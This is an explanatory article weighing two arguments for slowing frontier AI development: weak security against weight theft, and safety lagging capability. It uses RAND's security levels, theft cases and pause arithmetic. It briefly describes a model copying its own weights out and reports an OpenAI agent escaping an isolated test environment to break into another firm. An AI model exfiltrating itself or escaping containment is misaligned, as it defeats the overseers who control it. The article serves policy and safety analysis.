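# Should AI development slow down when models can be stolen or safety lags behind capability?

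## What are the two arguments for slowing AI development?

The first argument for slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is that a developer that cannot protect its models from theft should not build more dangerous ones yet. The second is that development should wait when capability grows faster than the means to make it safe. Neither depends on other common reasons for slowing down, such as jobs, energy use or distrust of the companies involved, and someone who expects a great deal of good from powerful AI can accept both. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

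A frontier model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. The developer finds these weights through training, in which software runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training requires many specialised chips and a lot of money, but copying the file requires almost none of either. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and remove its safeguards.

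Anthropic's recent history supplies a case for each argument. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explained why the company had rewritten its safety policy. Most readers took the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached certain capabilities, and Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of getting there within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection in that time, short of pausing development, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. A company in that position, about to start the training run, would be making something that it could not expect to keep from a foreign intelligence service. (Karnofsky still thinks that Anthropic should not slow down alone. He grants the problem and rejects the remedy.)

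In the other case, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than any earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 needed them, but could not rule it out. The company worried that the model might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, Karnofsky reported that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high and had also been unable to show that it was low. Anthropic's next model will be stronger, and the company could not determine by testing how risky the last one was.

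### The argument from theft

Theft here means the unauthorised copying of weights, code or research secrets, by an outsider or an insider. The argument needs five premises.

1. The next model would do serious harm in the hands of someone who removed its safeguards. (Empirical.)
2. Attackers who want the model exist, and they would probably get past the developer's present defences. (Empirical.)
3. The developer can build good enough defences, but at the present pace the model will be ready first. (Empirical.)
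4. The thieves could not soon get an equally dangerous model in some other way. (Empirical.)
5. A developer ought not to expose other people to this danger for the sake of having the model sooner. (A judgement of value.)

If all five hold, the developer should put off the training run until its defences are ready.

On the second premise, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* cites the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the jet's intellectual property alone, and China still stole many of the plans. This is evidence that a determined state can steal secrets from a well-funded target, though a fighter's plans pass through many more hands than a file of weights needs to.

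The third premise assumes that strong defences take a long time to build and that they can be built at all. If they take only weeks, there is hardly anything to wait for. If no company can ever keep out the best intelligence services, waiting until AI is secure means never building it, which is a much larger demand. The available estimates are informed guesses that fall between these extremes. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, graded protection from SL1, for amateur attackers, to SL5, for the most capable states. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people that aimed to make SL5 available to American developers within three years. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the companies' safety practices, put the minimum at a couple of years, based on conversations with security specialists, though its author admitted not knowing the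 details.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. If a rival would train an equally capable model three months later anyway, theft brings the danger forward by only three months, which weakens the case for waiting.

AI Lab Watch also gives a version of the argument in which theft is harmful even if the thief doesn't misuse the model. If the stolen model greatly speeds up AI research, the thief catches up at once and the original developer loses its lead, the months by which it was ahead of its closest rival. If the developer then spends time on safety, a competitor with the same model will overtake it. In this version, theft matters because it uses up the time that developers need for safety work under the second argument.

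A developer can copy part of a model's capability without its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found a flaw at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that exposed their models' full written reasoning, which makes distillation more effective. The researchers described their evidence that Chinese companies had already exploited the flaw as "suggestive but inconclusive". Distillation limits the theft argument, because a model's capability could still be copied through ordinary customer access even if its weights were perfectly secure. Restricting who may use the model would help prevent this, but delaying training until the weights are secure would not.

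### The argument from lagging safety

Security means keeping others out, while safety means making the system do no harm. Usage varies, however. Alex Stamos, in *AI Safety Part I*, a Stanford lecture, counts outsiders' attempts to manipulate a model's behaviour as a security problem and reserves the word "alignment" for getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, found that each company policy it covered commits to guarding the weights and, separately, to making the model safe to release. Neither commitment can replace the other, because a well-guarded model can still act on goals that nobody intended, and a thief can remove a well-behaved model's good behaviour. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists among its threats a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's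 computers, which is both a security and a safety problem.

In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, summarized the core of the safety argument. He argues that safety progress takes time, and that developers fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity. He thinks having AI systems do most of the safety research helps a great deal, but that it still matters how much time those systems get. The full argument needs more premises than this summary gives.

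1. Above some level of capability, a system that its developer has not made safe could cause a catastrophe. (Empirical.)
2. At the present pace, developers will reach that level before they can make such a system safe, or can tell whether it is. (Empirical.)
3. Safety work done during a delay would lower the danger, and lower it fast enough to matter. (Empirical.)
4. The delay would not just leave the same step to someone less careful. (Empirical.)
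5. The reduction in danger is worth more than the benefits that the delay postpones, its opportunity cost. (Largely a judgement of value.)
6. When nobody can tell whether a system is safe, its developer should treat it as though it may not be. (A judgement of value.)

The Opus 4 case depends on the sixth premise. Karnofsky calls the region between "we cannot show that the risk is low" and "we can show that it is high" a grey zone, and expects companies to spend a long time in it. Companies can't settle what to do there by running another experiment, because the difficulty is that no decisive experiment exists, so someone has to bear the burden of proof. Those who would put it on the developer can point to aviation and nuclear power, where regulators demand a detailed safety case in advance. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to ask at least as much of a company whose failure could kill everyone.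 Karnofsky replies that he sees little appetite among policymakers for assuming that AI is dangerous until proven safe, and he fears that a company that stopped on such grounds would look as if it were crying wolf.

The fifth premise depends partly on facts, such as how large the benefits are, and partly on whose interests count. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations, which is one reason he favours a delay of years. Someone who counts only people alive today will accept less delay.

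### Capability frontier and safety range

The second argument is easier to follow using a framework from Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), which places AI systems on a single scale of power. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it can build and use safely. The developer's task is to keep the frontier within the safety range.

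As an invented example, suppose the frontier is at 50 and the safety range is at 60. If the frontier rises by 4 points a month and the range by 2, the ten-point margin is gone after five months, when both are at 70. After a year the frontier is at 98 and the range is at 84, so the developer is running systems 14 points beyond what it can handle.

Carlsmith names three factors that decide the outcome:

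- **Safety progress** extends the range. Better control over a system's motivations does this, and so do tighter limits on what a system is able to do if it misbehaves.
- **Risk evaluation** locates the frontier and the range, and forecasts where the next step will land. Tests for dangerous capabilities belong here.
- **Capability restraint** holds the frontier back. It may come from one company's caution, from limits on chips or money, from agreements between rivals or from a government's enforcement.

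His analogy is an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way ahead is clear. Weak risk evaluation makes it hard to know when to stop. If tests show only that the safety range ends somewhere between 50 and 70, a developer at 55 does not know whether it has already gone too far, and a cautious one would have stopped at 50.

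Carlsmith calls this a toy model. Real capability has many dimensions, and "safely" has no definite meaning until someone sets an acceptable probability of failure. The toy model also doesn't prove that a ceiling exists, and he notes that someone who thinks AI is safe by default might not draw one. He designed it for loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, but says it extends to other dangers that grow with capability. Theft fits quite well, because a stronger AI model attracts stronger thieves and does more damage in their hands. Any given standard of security is therefore good enough only up to some level of capability. If that level is 45, the developer at 50 is already over its limit, however well its safety research is going.

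### Behind today, or falling further behind

"Safety lags behind capability" can mean that safety is behind today (a gap in level) or that it falls further behind every month (a gap in rate). The difference matters for policy, as the same invented scale shows.

| | Gap in level | Gap in rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier and safety range today | 70 and 60 | 50 and 60 |
| Monthly rise of each | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
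| Position today | 10 points over | 10 points to spare |
| Position in a year, with no change | 10 points over | 14 points over |
| Effect of a pause in capability | Just over three months closes the gap for good | Five months moves the crossing from month 5 to month 15 |

A single pause can close the gap in level, after which development can return to its old speed, but it only delays the problem when the gap is in rate. Lasting solutions to the gap in rate are to slow development for as long as the imbalance persists or to speed up safety research. The table is based on the disputable assumption that safety work continues at full speed while capability stands still. The developer with the gap in rate also looks perfectly safe today, so a rule that takes effect only after visible trouble will miss it.

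Public statements mix the two arguments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was describing rates when he wrote in June 2026 that AI had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions moved far more slowly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also describing rates when he said that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to harden itself, as quoted the following month in Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. Rapid progress can also widen the gap by drawing effort away from safeguards. Transformer reported that the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, said it lacked proper internet controls because models were improving so fast that it had put its effort into harder tests instead.

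The theft argument depends mostly on how secure a developer is. Building SL5 protection is a project that more or less ends, and a developer that finished it could return to its old pace, at least until attackers improved.

### Slowing, pausing and deleting

A slowdown reduces the speed of capability gains, and a pause stops them for a time. Both affect models that do not exist yet, so neither helps a developer that has already trained a model too dangerous to keep. Deletion, which means destroying every copy of a model that its owner cannot protect, does help in that case, so it belongs mainly to the argument from theft.

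Writers often conflate the two arguments. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, notes that "pacing", the favoured term in 2026, is vague and could cover many policies. Carlsmith warns against imagining one long pause after which the race resumes as before. He prefers a check at every new level of capability, with a real chance of passing it.

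What restraint can achieve depends on whether one company acts alone or many act together. A company acting alone can "burn a lead", in Carlsmith's phrase. If it is six months ahead, it can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind. It can also drop out of the race, but the remaining companies would still pose the danger. Collective restraint, through regulation within a country or agreement between countries, has no such limit, but somebody must organise and enforce it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's main stated reason for revising its policy was that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do, and that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less responsible ones.

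Carlsmith uses a simple example to dispute the common conclusion that everyone must therefore rush. In it, a country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, rushing too lowers the danger by ten points, but if the rival holds back, rushing raises it by forty. Each side may therefore do best by matching the other, which makes mutual restraint stable once both expect it. The figures are illustrative, and the result depends on both sides believing in the danger, because a government that doesn't will rush whatever its rival does.

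### Earlier forms of the idea

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general principle "differential technological development". The principle is to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall speed.

For years, people worried about AI mostly worked on making it safe rather than on slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that they had enthusiastically taken on the enormous difficulty of making AI safe but made little effort to overcome the difficulty of slowing it down. She defined slowing down to include any general loss of speed, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to a category of work until there was strong confidence in its safety. She countered the belief that nobody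 can hold back a valuable technology with cases where people had, including human cloning and the moratorium that early genetic engineers imposed on themselves. One of her examples also shows the harm that restraint can do. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Three months later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. None of the leading developers did so. That year Karnofsky worked with METR on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a specified precaution if a model reaches a specified capability. He has since written that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of these commitments.

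More recent proposals involve longer delays. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for a grim 2025 forecast, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, but they think people can delay it until the world is ready.

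## How easily could a leading developer's models be stolen?

Public evidence suggests that leading developers can't yet keep out the strongest attackers. If they could, the risk of theft would be little reason to slow down. An amateur would almost certainly fail to steal a leading model's weights. A well-funded criminal group might succeed, and a major intelligence service that made the theft a top priority probably would. These are rough judgements, because companies keep the details of their defences secret and most published estimates are informed impressions.

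### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues built their scale for *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They sorted attacks by the people, time and money behind them, then worked out what a defender would need to stop each kind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) used the same five classes of attacker to study the theft of research secrets.

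| Level | Attack it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
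| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

SL1 is ordinary good security practice. The company encrypts its data, requires two-factor authentication, updates its software fairly often and relies on commercial security products. This stops attackers who try many targets at random and move on when one resists.

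At SL2 the company follows good security practice everywhere and begins to give the weights extra protection. It keeps them on servers and never on laptops, logs every sensitive interaction with them, and pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. SL2 does not address insider threats, which Nevo and colleagues count among the biggest risks for a company at that level.

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. They have far less money than a criminal syndicate but much better access, and RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment. At this level, staff work with the model through software that makes the file difficult to copy, and sensitive access needs more than one person's approval. The company also watches for unusual behaviour and hires elite testers, some of whom pose as disloyal employees.

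From SL3 upwards, the defenders assume that an attacker already has some access or ability they don't know about, so the company needs two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A hypothetical attacker with an even chance of passing each layer would get through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% of the time and eight about 0.4%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. One bribed administrator with authority over several of them would undo much of the benefit.

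SL4 requires the company to enforce its rules in hardware, rather than trust software, at the most important points. One measure is confidential computing, in which chips shield the weights from the rest of the machine even while the model is running. Another is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. If the weights fill two terabytes and the only connection out of the secure area carries 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who took over the whole connection would need about 230 days to copy them out. But that connection can carry only about 16,000 words a second, enough to answer a few hundred customers at once. A company with millions of customers needs far more capacity, which a thief could also use. Some of RAND's experts thought the limit extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

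At SL5, the company keeps the weights, except for the copies that serve customers, on a network with no outside connection. It supervises everyone who enters, buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources or makes its own, and gives its executives and key staff personal protection. It also accepts slower repairs when a quick fix would require plugging in an outside device.

Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. They thought nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products. They left out measures that would need new science, so most of the remaining work is engineering, but they thought it might take around five years. They also expected a company to need help from the national security community. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list government-standard staff vetting among the measures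 a company might need at the higher levels to protect its research secrets. A company may be unable to take some of those measures without government help.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical. SL4 and SL5 are best read as the middle of a wide range of opinion, so a developer that completed every item on the SL5 list would still not know that it was safe from a major power.

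### How attackers get in

Nevo and colleagues listed 38 attack methods in nine categories, and attackers have already used the great majority of them against real targets. Many of the methods don't involve writing malicious code.

Using stolen credentials is among the easiest ways to steal a model. An attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password, or finds an exposed one, and then uses it to work towards more sensitive systems. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, gives the example of Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers. In 2022 Lapsus$ got into Nvidia by deceiving people, without advanced hacking tools, and took source code and the login details of 71,000 employees. It also stole source code from Microsoft.

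Insiders may steal a model on their own initiative, or an outside power may bribe or threaten employees or send its own recruits to apply for jobs. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major source of risk. Attackers can also go through a supplier. In the theft of the F-35 plans, Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others. AI developers have a similar problem because they depend on many cloud providers, chip makers and free software written by strangers. Physical attacks range from tampering with a device in an employee's home to breaking into a data centre or, in the extreme case, a military takeover.

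Defences against one of these routes do little against the others. A company with excellent encryption can still have its weights stolen if a forgotten copy sits on a poorly guarded server.

Attackers can also try more than once. RAND's experts scored each method by the chance that a single operation using it would succeed, and Nevo and colleagues pointed out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. In a hypothetical case where each attempt independently had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 64%. The best-equipped states can run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind in a year, across all their targets.

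### Where developers stand

The speaker in the 2024 talk, who had left Anthropic two years earlier, placed most AI companies between SL2 and SL3 and called this an informed guess. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind, but noted that companies do not publish this information. Both estimates come from people who have good contacts in the industry and want companies to spend more on security. Some developers may have moved up since the estimates were made, but a developer at SL3 would still be two levels short of stopping a top-priority state operation.

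The companies do not promise much more in their published policies. AI Lab Watch compared those policies with RAND's scale, in a review that appears to predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. Google DeepMind recommended protection ranging from about SL2 to about SL4, with SL4 for when AI does nearly all AI research without people, but it stressed that these were recommendations. OpenAI's "High" standard seemed to AI Lab Watch to be SL2 or slightly better, though its wording was too vague to tell whether the company met it. OpenAI had promised a stricter "Critical" standard but had not yet defined it.

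Anthropic made the strongest claim. It said it had put in place a security standard that protected it well against most attackers, with two large exceptions. The first was state programmes that target the company specifically, along with about ten other groups with comparable resources. The second was insiders who can request access to the systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch objected that this second group may include many employees, and that an outsider who hacks one of their accounts gets the same access. Anthropic also planned a later standard that would protect against states, but had not specified it.

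All three companies left themselves room to do less if a rival went ahead without similar precautions. Outsiders also have little way to check what the companies say about themselves. AI Lab Watch argued that a company could not prove its security level even if it wanted to. RAND's lists don't solve this, because Nevo and colleagues offered them as guidance, not as a standard for auditors to certify. A company can also be wrong about how well it has isolated its own systems. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got out of what the company had called "a highly isolated environment" and broke into another firm, Hugging Face, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*.

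A draft standard for the top security level now exists. Thiergart's task force, part of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, has groups working on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a draft standard and a roadmap among the main products, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a version of the standard in May as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort towards the same goal.

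The task force wants American developers to be able to switch SL5 on within one to three months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's staff profile *Lisa Thiergart*. The Foresight Institute's speaker profile, also titled *Lisa Thiergart*, gives 2028 as the target for protection against attacks by states. RAND's figure of about five years, counted from 2024, gives 2029. Both dates assume that the work gets enough money and attention, and a developer able to switch SL5 on would not necessarily be running it every day.

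Companies have reasons not to adopt SL5. The 2024 talk estimated that it would cost roughly a third of an AI company's budget, though the speaker had little confidence in the figure. AI Lab Watch expects SL5 to slow development and to put any company that adopts it alone at a disadvantage. Thiergart doubts that companies can copy the government's methods, because security clearances take too long, many of the best engineers are not American citizens, and few of them want to move to a data centre in the desert. She also left open whether a company could still run its models for customers under SL5. If it couldn't, it would have to choose between the highest security and most of its income.

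### What thieves have taken so far

As of early October 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that an attacker had stolen the weights of a leading closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. This is only weak evidence that no theft has occurred. National security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. State hackers often stay inside a network for years before anyone notices, and a thief who wanted to keep using a stolen model would have good reason to stay quiet.

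However, model weights have leaked. RAND counts one clear case and one arguable case in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4. Neither case involved a break-in by a foreign intelligence service, so they are weak evidence of how the best attackers would fare against the best defences. They do show that a leak is permanent, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

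The best-documented theft from a frontier developer involved trade secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Thiergart had cited the case in 2025 because many people regard Google as a leader in security. Ding was an employee with legitimate access, the kind of attacker that SL2 does not cover.

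In April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. Anthropic had released the model only to selected organisations. Such access lets outsiders use a model, but it doesn't give them the weights, and the developer can cut it off.

Distillation has happened on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The count and the attribution are Anthropic's own, and the company has a commercial interest. If the accusation is right, rivals found it worthwhile to copy a leading model by querying it. That is some evidence of their motives, but it doesn't show whether they could have taken the weights.

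These cases are good evidence that capable people want what frontier developers have and that employees and contractors are weak points. The evidence that a state could steal the weights themselves is indirect. It comes from the security experts' estimates and from what states have done to other well-defended targets, as when Chinese hackers stole 22 million American government personnel records.

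### What a thief gains

Someone who steals the weights can use the model at once, without doing any research. Nevo and colleagues cite an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, and a cost of less than half a cent for producing a thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are from 2024, and newer models cost more to train, but training a model still costs far more than running it.

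The thief also escapes the developer's filters and monitoring, and may be able to remove the model's safeguards cheaply. The speaker in the 2024 talk said his research group spent a few hundred dollars removing the safeguards from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. This was fairly harmless because Llama 2 was not very capable, but there is no known way to stop someone who has a stronger model's weights from doing the same.

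A thief can also train a stolen model further, either to adapt it to special tasks or to build on it instead of starting from nothing. The weights can reveal some of the methods the developer used to make them.

Those methods may be worth more than any one model. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times as many chips to get the same result, and stealing the newer methods would remove that disadvantage. The developer could also use them in every later model it trains, whereas stolen weights would give it only one model.

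Methods are also harder to guard. A file of several terabytes takes time to move and may set off an alarm, but an important idea can fit into a few lines of code or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts and listed 44 ways of stealing such secrets, including six missing from RAND's scheme. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference or take their knowledge to a new employer. Security for the weights doesn't address these leaks, so a company could reach SL4 for its weights while its research secrets had only SL2 protection.

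### What a thief still lacks

Running a frontier model takes specialised chips, and running millions of copies takes a great many. A criminal group might get enough chips for its own purposes. A state that wanted to offer the model across its economy, or use it for AI research, would need data centres on the scale of the developer's own. AI Lab Watch describes a hypothetical system that is as useful to an AI company as making its employees ten times faster, and predicts that overall progress would speed up only about threefold because chips matter more than labour. A thief with fewer chips than the original developer could make less use of the same system.

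Using stolen methods takes even more resources, because a training recipe is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and skilled engineers to carry it out. DeepSeek became competitive with American companies on several tests in 2025 and reported spending only $5.6 million on the final training run of one model. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Good methods reduced the number of chips DeepSeek needed for each result, but it still needed many. A thief without such resources could sell the recipe to someone who has them.

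The thief also gets only one version of the model, while the developer keeps the staff who built it and continues to train new ones. The stolen copy loses value as better models appear, unless the thief can improve it or steal again. Research secrets can stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years. The developer's remaining lead depends on how quickly the thief can use the stolen model to build better ones. The danger from misuse lasts longer, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after its developer has built a better model.

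## Does the risk of theft justify slowing down?

The risk of theft justifies a delay only if the delay makes theft much less likely. A developer that pauses without improving its defences gives rivals time to catch up, and a thief can still take its next model. The case for delay therefore depends on how long strong security takes to build and how much of its lead the developer loses in that time.

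### Misuse, lead and timing

The argument comes in three versions, which call for delays of different lengths.

In the misuse version of the argument, thieves get a dangerous model without safeguards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, where he worried about theft by terrorists and rogue states. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that the leading models were starting to give their users a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, which outsiders cannot try freely, so China would have to steal it to learn what it can do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which makes them more tempting targets.

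How long a developer should wait because of the risk of theft depends on which thieves it fears. SL3 or SL4 might be enough to stop criminals and terrorists, while stopping a major intelligence service calls for SL5. A state that steals a model has reasons to keep it away from terrorists, so defences that stop all but the strongest states would still prevent some of the harm.

AI Lab Watch argues that if a developer's model is stolen, the developer loses lead time it could have used for safety. This argument applies only to a thief with a great many chips, which in practice means China. Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, after which the United States and China would race with no time for precautions. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, but one or two months would leave none.

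In the timing version of the argument, developers should delay capability work because security against states takes years to build. Aschenbrenner warned that a developer that starts on security too late will be close to superintelligence while its defences are still years from ready. It would then have to either press ahead and in effect hand the model to China, or wait and risk losing its lead.

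The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that the United States might not lose its lead by waiting. If American companies race to superhuman AI with their present defences, China could have it right after them. Pacing capabilities while "sprinting to increase security" could therefore give the United States a larger lead at the level of capability where a lead matters most. The AI Futures Project calls this only a possibility and gives no calculation for it, but its other estimates include some of the numbers needed for a simple one.

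### When a pause enlarges the lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in raw capability by about 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. China would need the extra time because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would cut off the supply of new models and algorithms.

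Some notation helps here:

- L is the lead at the start, in months.
- d is the length of the pause, in months.
- k is the lead lost in each month of the pause.
- p is the chance of prompt theft without the pause, and q is the chance of prompt theft with it.

Suppose that a prompt theft wipes out the whole lead, and that without one the developer keeps all of it. The expected lead is then (1 − p)L without a pause and (1 − q)(L − kd) with one. Pausing leaves the larger expected lead if

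(1 − q)(L − kd) > (1 − p)L

This example uses L = 6, the middle of the estimated range. If a six-month lead would run out after a year-long pause, it shrinks by half a month for each month of the pause, so k = 0.5. The example also assumes that a four-month pause (d = 4) cuts the chance of theft from 70% to 20%, though nobody has measured these figures.

The pause uses up two months of the developer's six-month lead and leaves four. The developer has an 80% chance of keeping those four months, so its expected lead is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 months. Without the pause, it has a 30% chance of keeping all six, so its expected lead is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months. The two options break even if the pause lowers the risk of theft, q, to 55%, because 0.45 × 4 is also 1.8. If security doesn't improve during the pause and q stays at 70%, the expected lead falls to 1.2 months, which is worse than not pausing.

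The result is sensitive to the assumptions. In this table each row changes one number from the example.

| Case | Lead left after the pause | Expected lead with the pause | Expected lead without it | Pausing is better if q is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example | 4 months | 3.2 months | 1.8 months | 55% |
| Security does not improve (q = 70%) | 4 months | 1.2 months | 1.8 months | 55% |
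| China keeps up the old American pace (k = 1) | 2 months | 1.6 months | 1.8 months | 10% |
| The pause lasts eight months (d = 8) | 2 months | 1.6 months | 1.8 months | 10% |
| Theft was unlikely anyway (p = 30%) | 4 months | 3.2 months | 4.2 months | No value of q is low enough |

The pause helps the developer only if it multiplies the chance of keeping the model by more than L/(L − kd). In the example that is 1.5, so the chance has to rise from 30% to more than 45%. A developer whose chance is already above two-thirds can't gain from this pause, because even perfect security would not make up for the lost months.

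The available evidence about p and q is all opinion. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, polled security professionals anonymously at workshops and found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. That supports a high p, although a theft before 2030 might not be prompt. On q, Aschenbrenner cited a security expert who thought that China, if it made the theft its top priority, would probably succeed even against a complete private crash programme. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance to single digits. If the expert is right, q is above 50% for a company acting without the government, which is close to break-even in the example, and below 10% for a government project.

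But nobody expects to build such defences in four months. Dean forecast that going from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months if the government made it a top priority, and AI Lab Watch estimates a couple of years. With L = 6 and k = 0.5, a 12-month halt uses up the entire lead, so a country that halted development until it reached SL5 would have no lead left by the time its security was in place.

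A pause looks much easier to justify if developers do most of the security work before they stop. If the SL5 task force meets its goal, they would need to pause for at most three months. That would shorten the lead by one and a half months, and q would only have to fall below 60%. The lead version therefore supports a short pause at the end of a long security programme, but gives little support to stopping now and starting the programme afterwards.

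The model doesn't count the safety research that developers could do during the pause, which understates the case for pausing. It also omits misuse and treats every month of lead as equally valuable, although Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a month or two adds almost no safety. If a developer needs at least three months of lead to do anything useful, its chance of having them in the example is 80% with the pause and 30% without.

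The calculation also applies to a country rather than a single company. In early 2025, Miles Brundage judged in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. A company three months ahead of an American rival would end up a month behind if it paused for four months and the rival didn't slow down, however good its own security had become. For this reason, the AI Futures Project assumes that the federal government would enforce the pause on everyone, though it thinks state governments or an agreement between companies might be enough for some of its proposals.

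Even then, the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone. Its researchers disagree about whether developers should slow sharply now. Some think this would clearly do more good than harm, while others expect the effect to be neutral or slightly positive.

### Whether waiting for security is waiting for something possible

Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, calls people "security doomers" if they think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. To them, waiting until models are secure makes no sense. Brundage finds this view reasonable but rejects it.

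He would protect less, concentrating on the weights of the most capable models and accepting that many research secrets will leak. The weights are a large file, and almost nobody needs direct access to it, not even the researchers who work on the model. He therefore thinks engineers can design a data centre that lets people use the model but makes the file very hard to remove.

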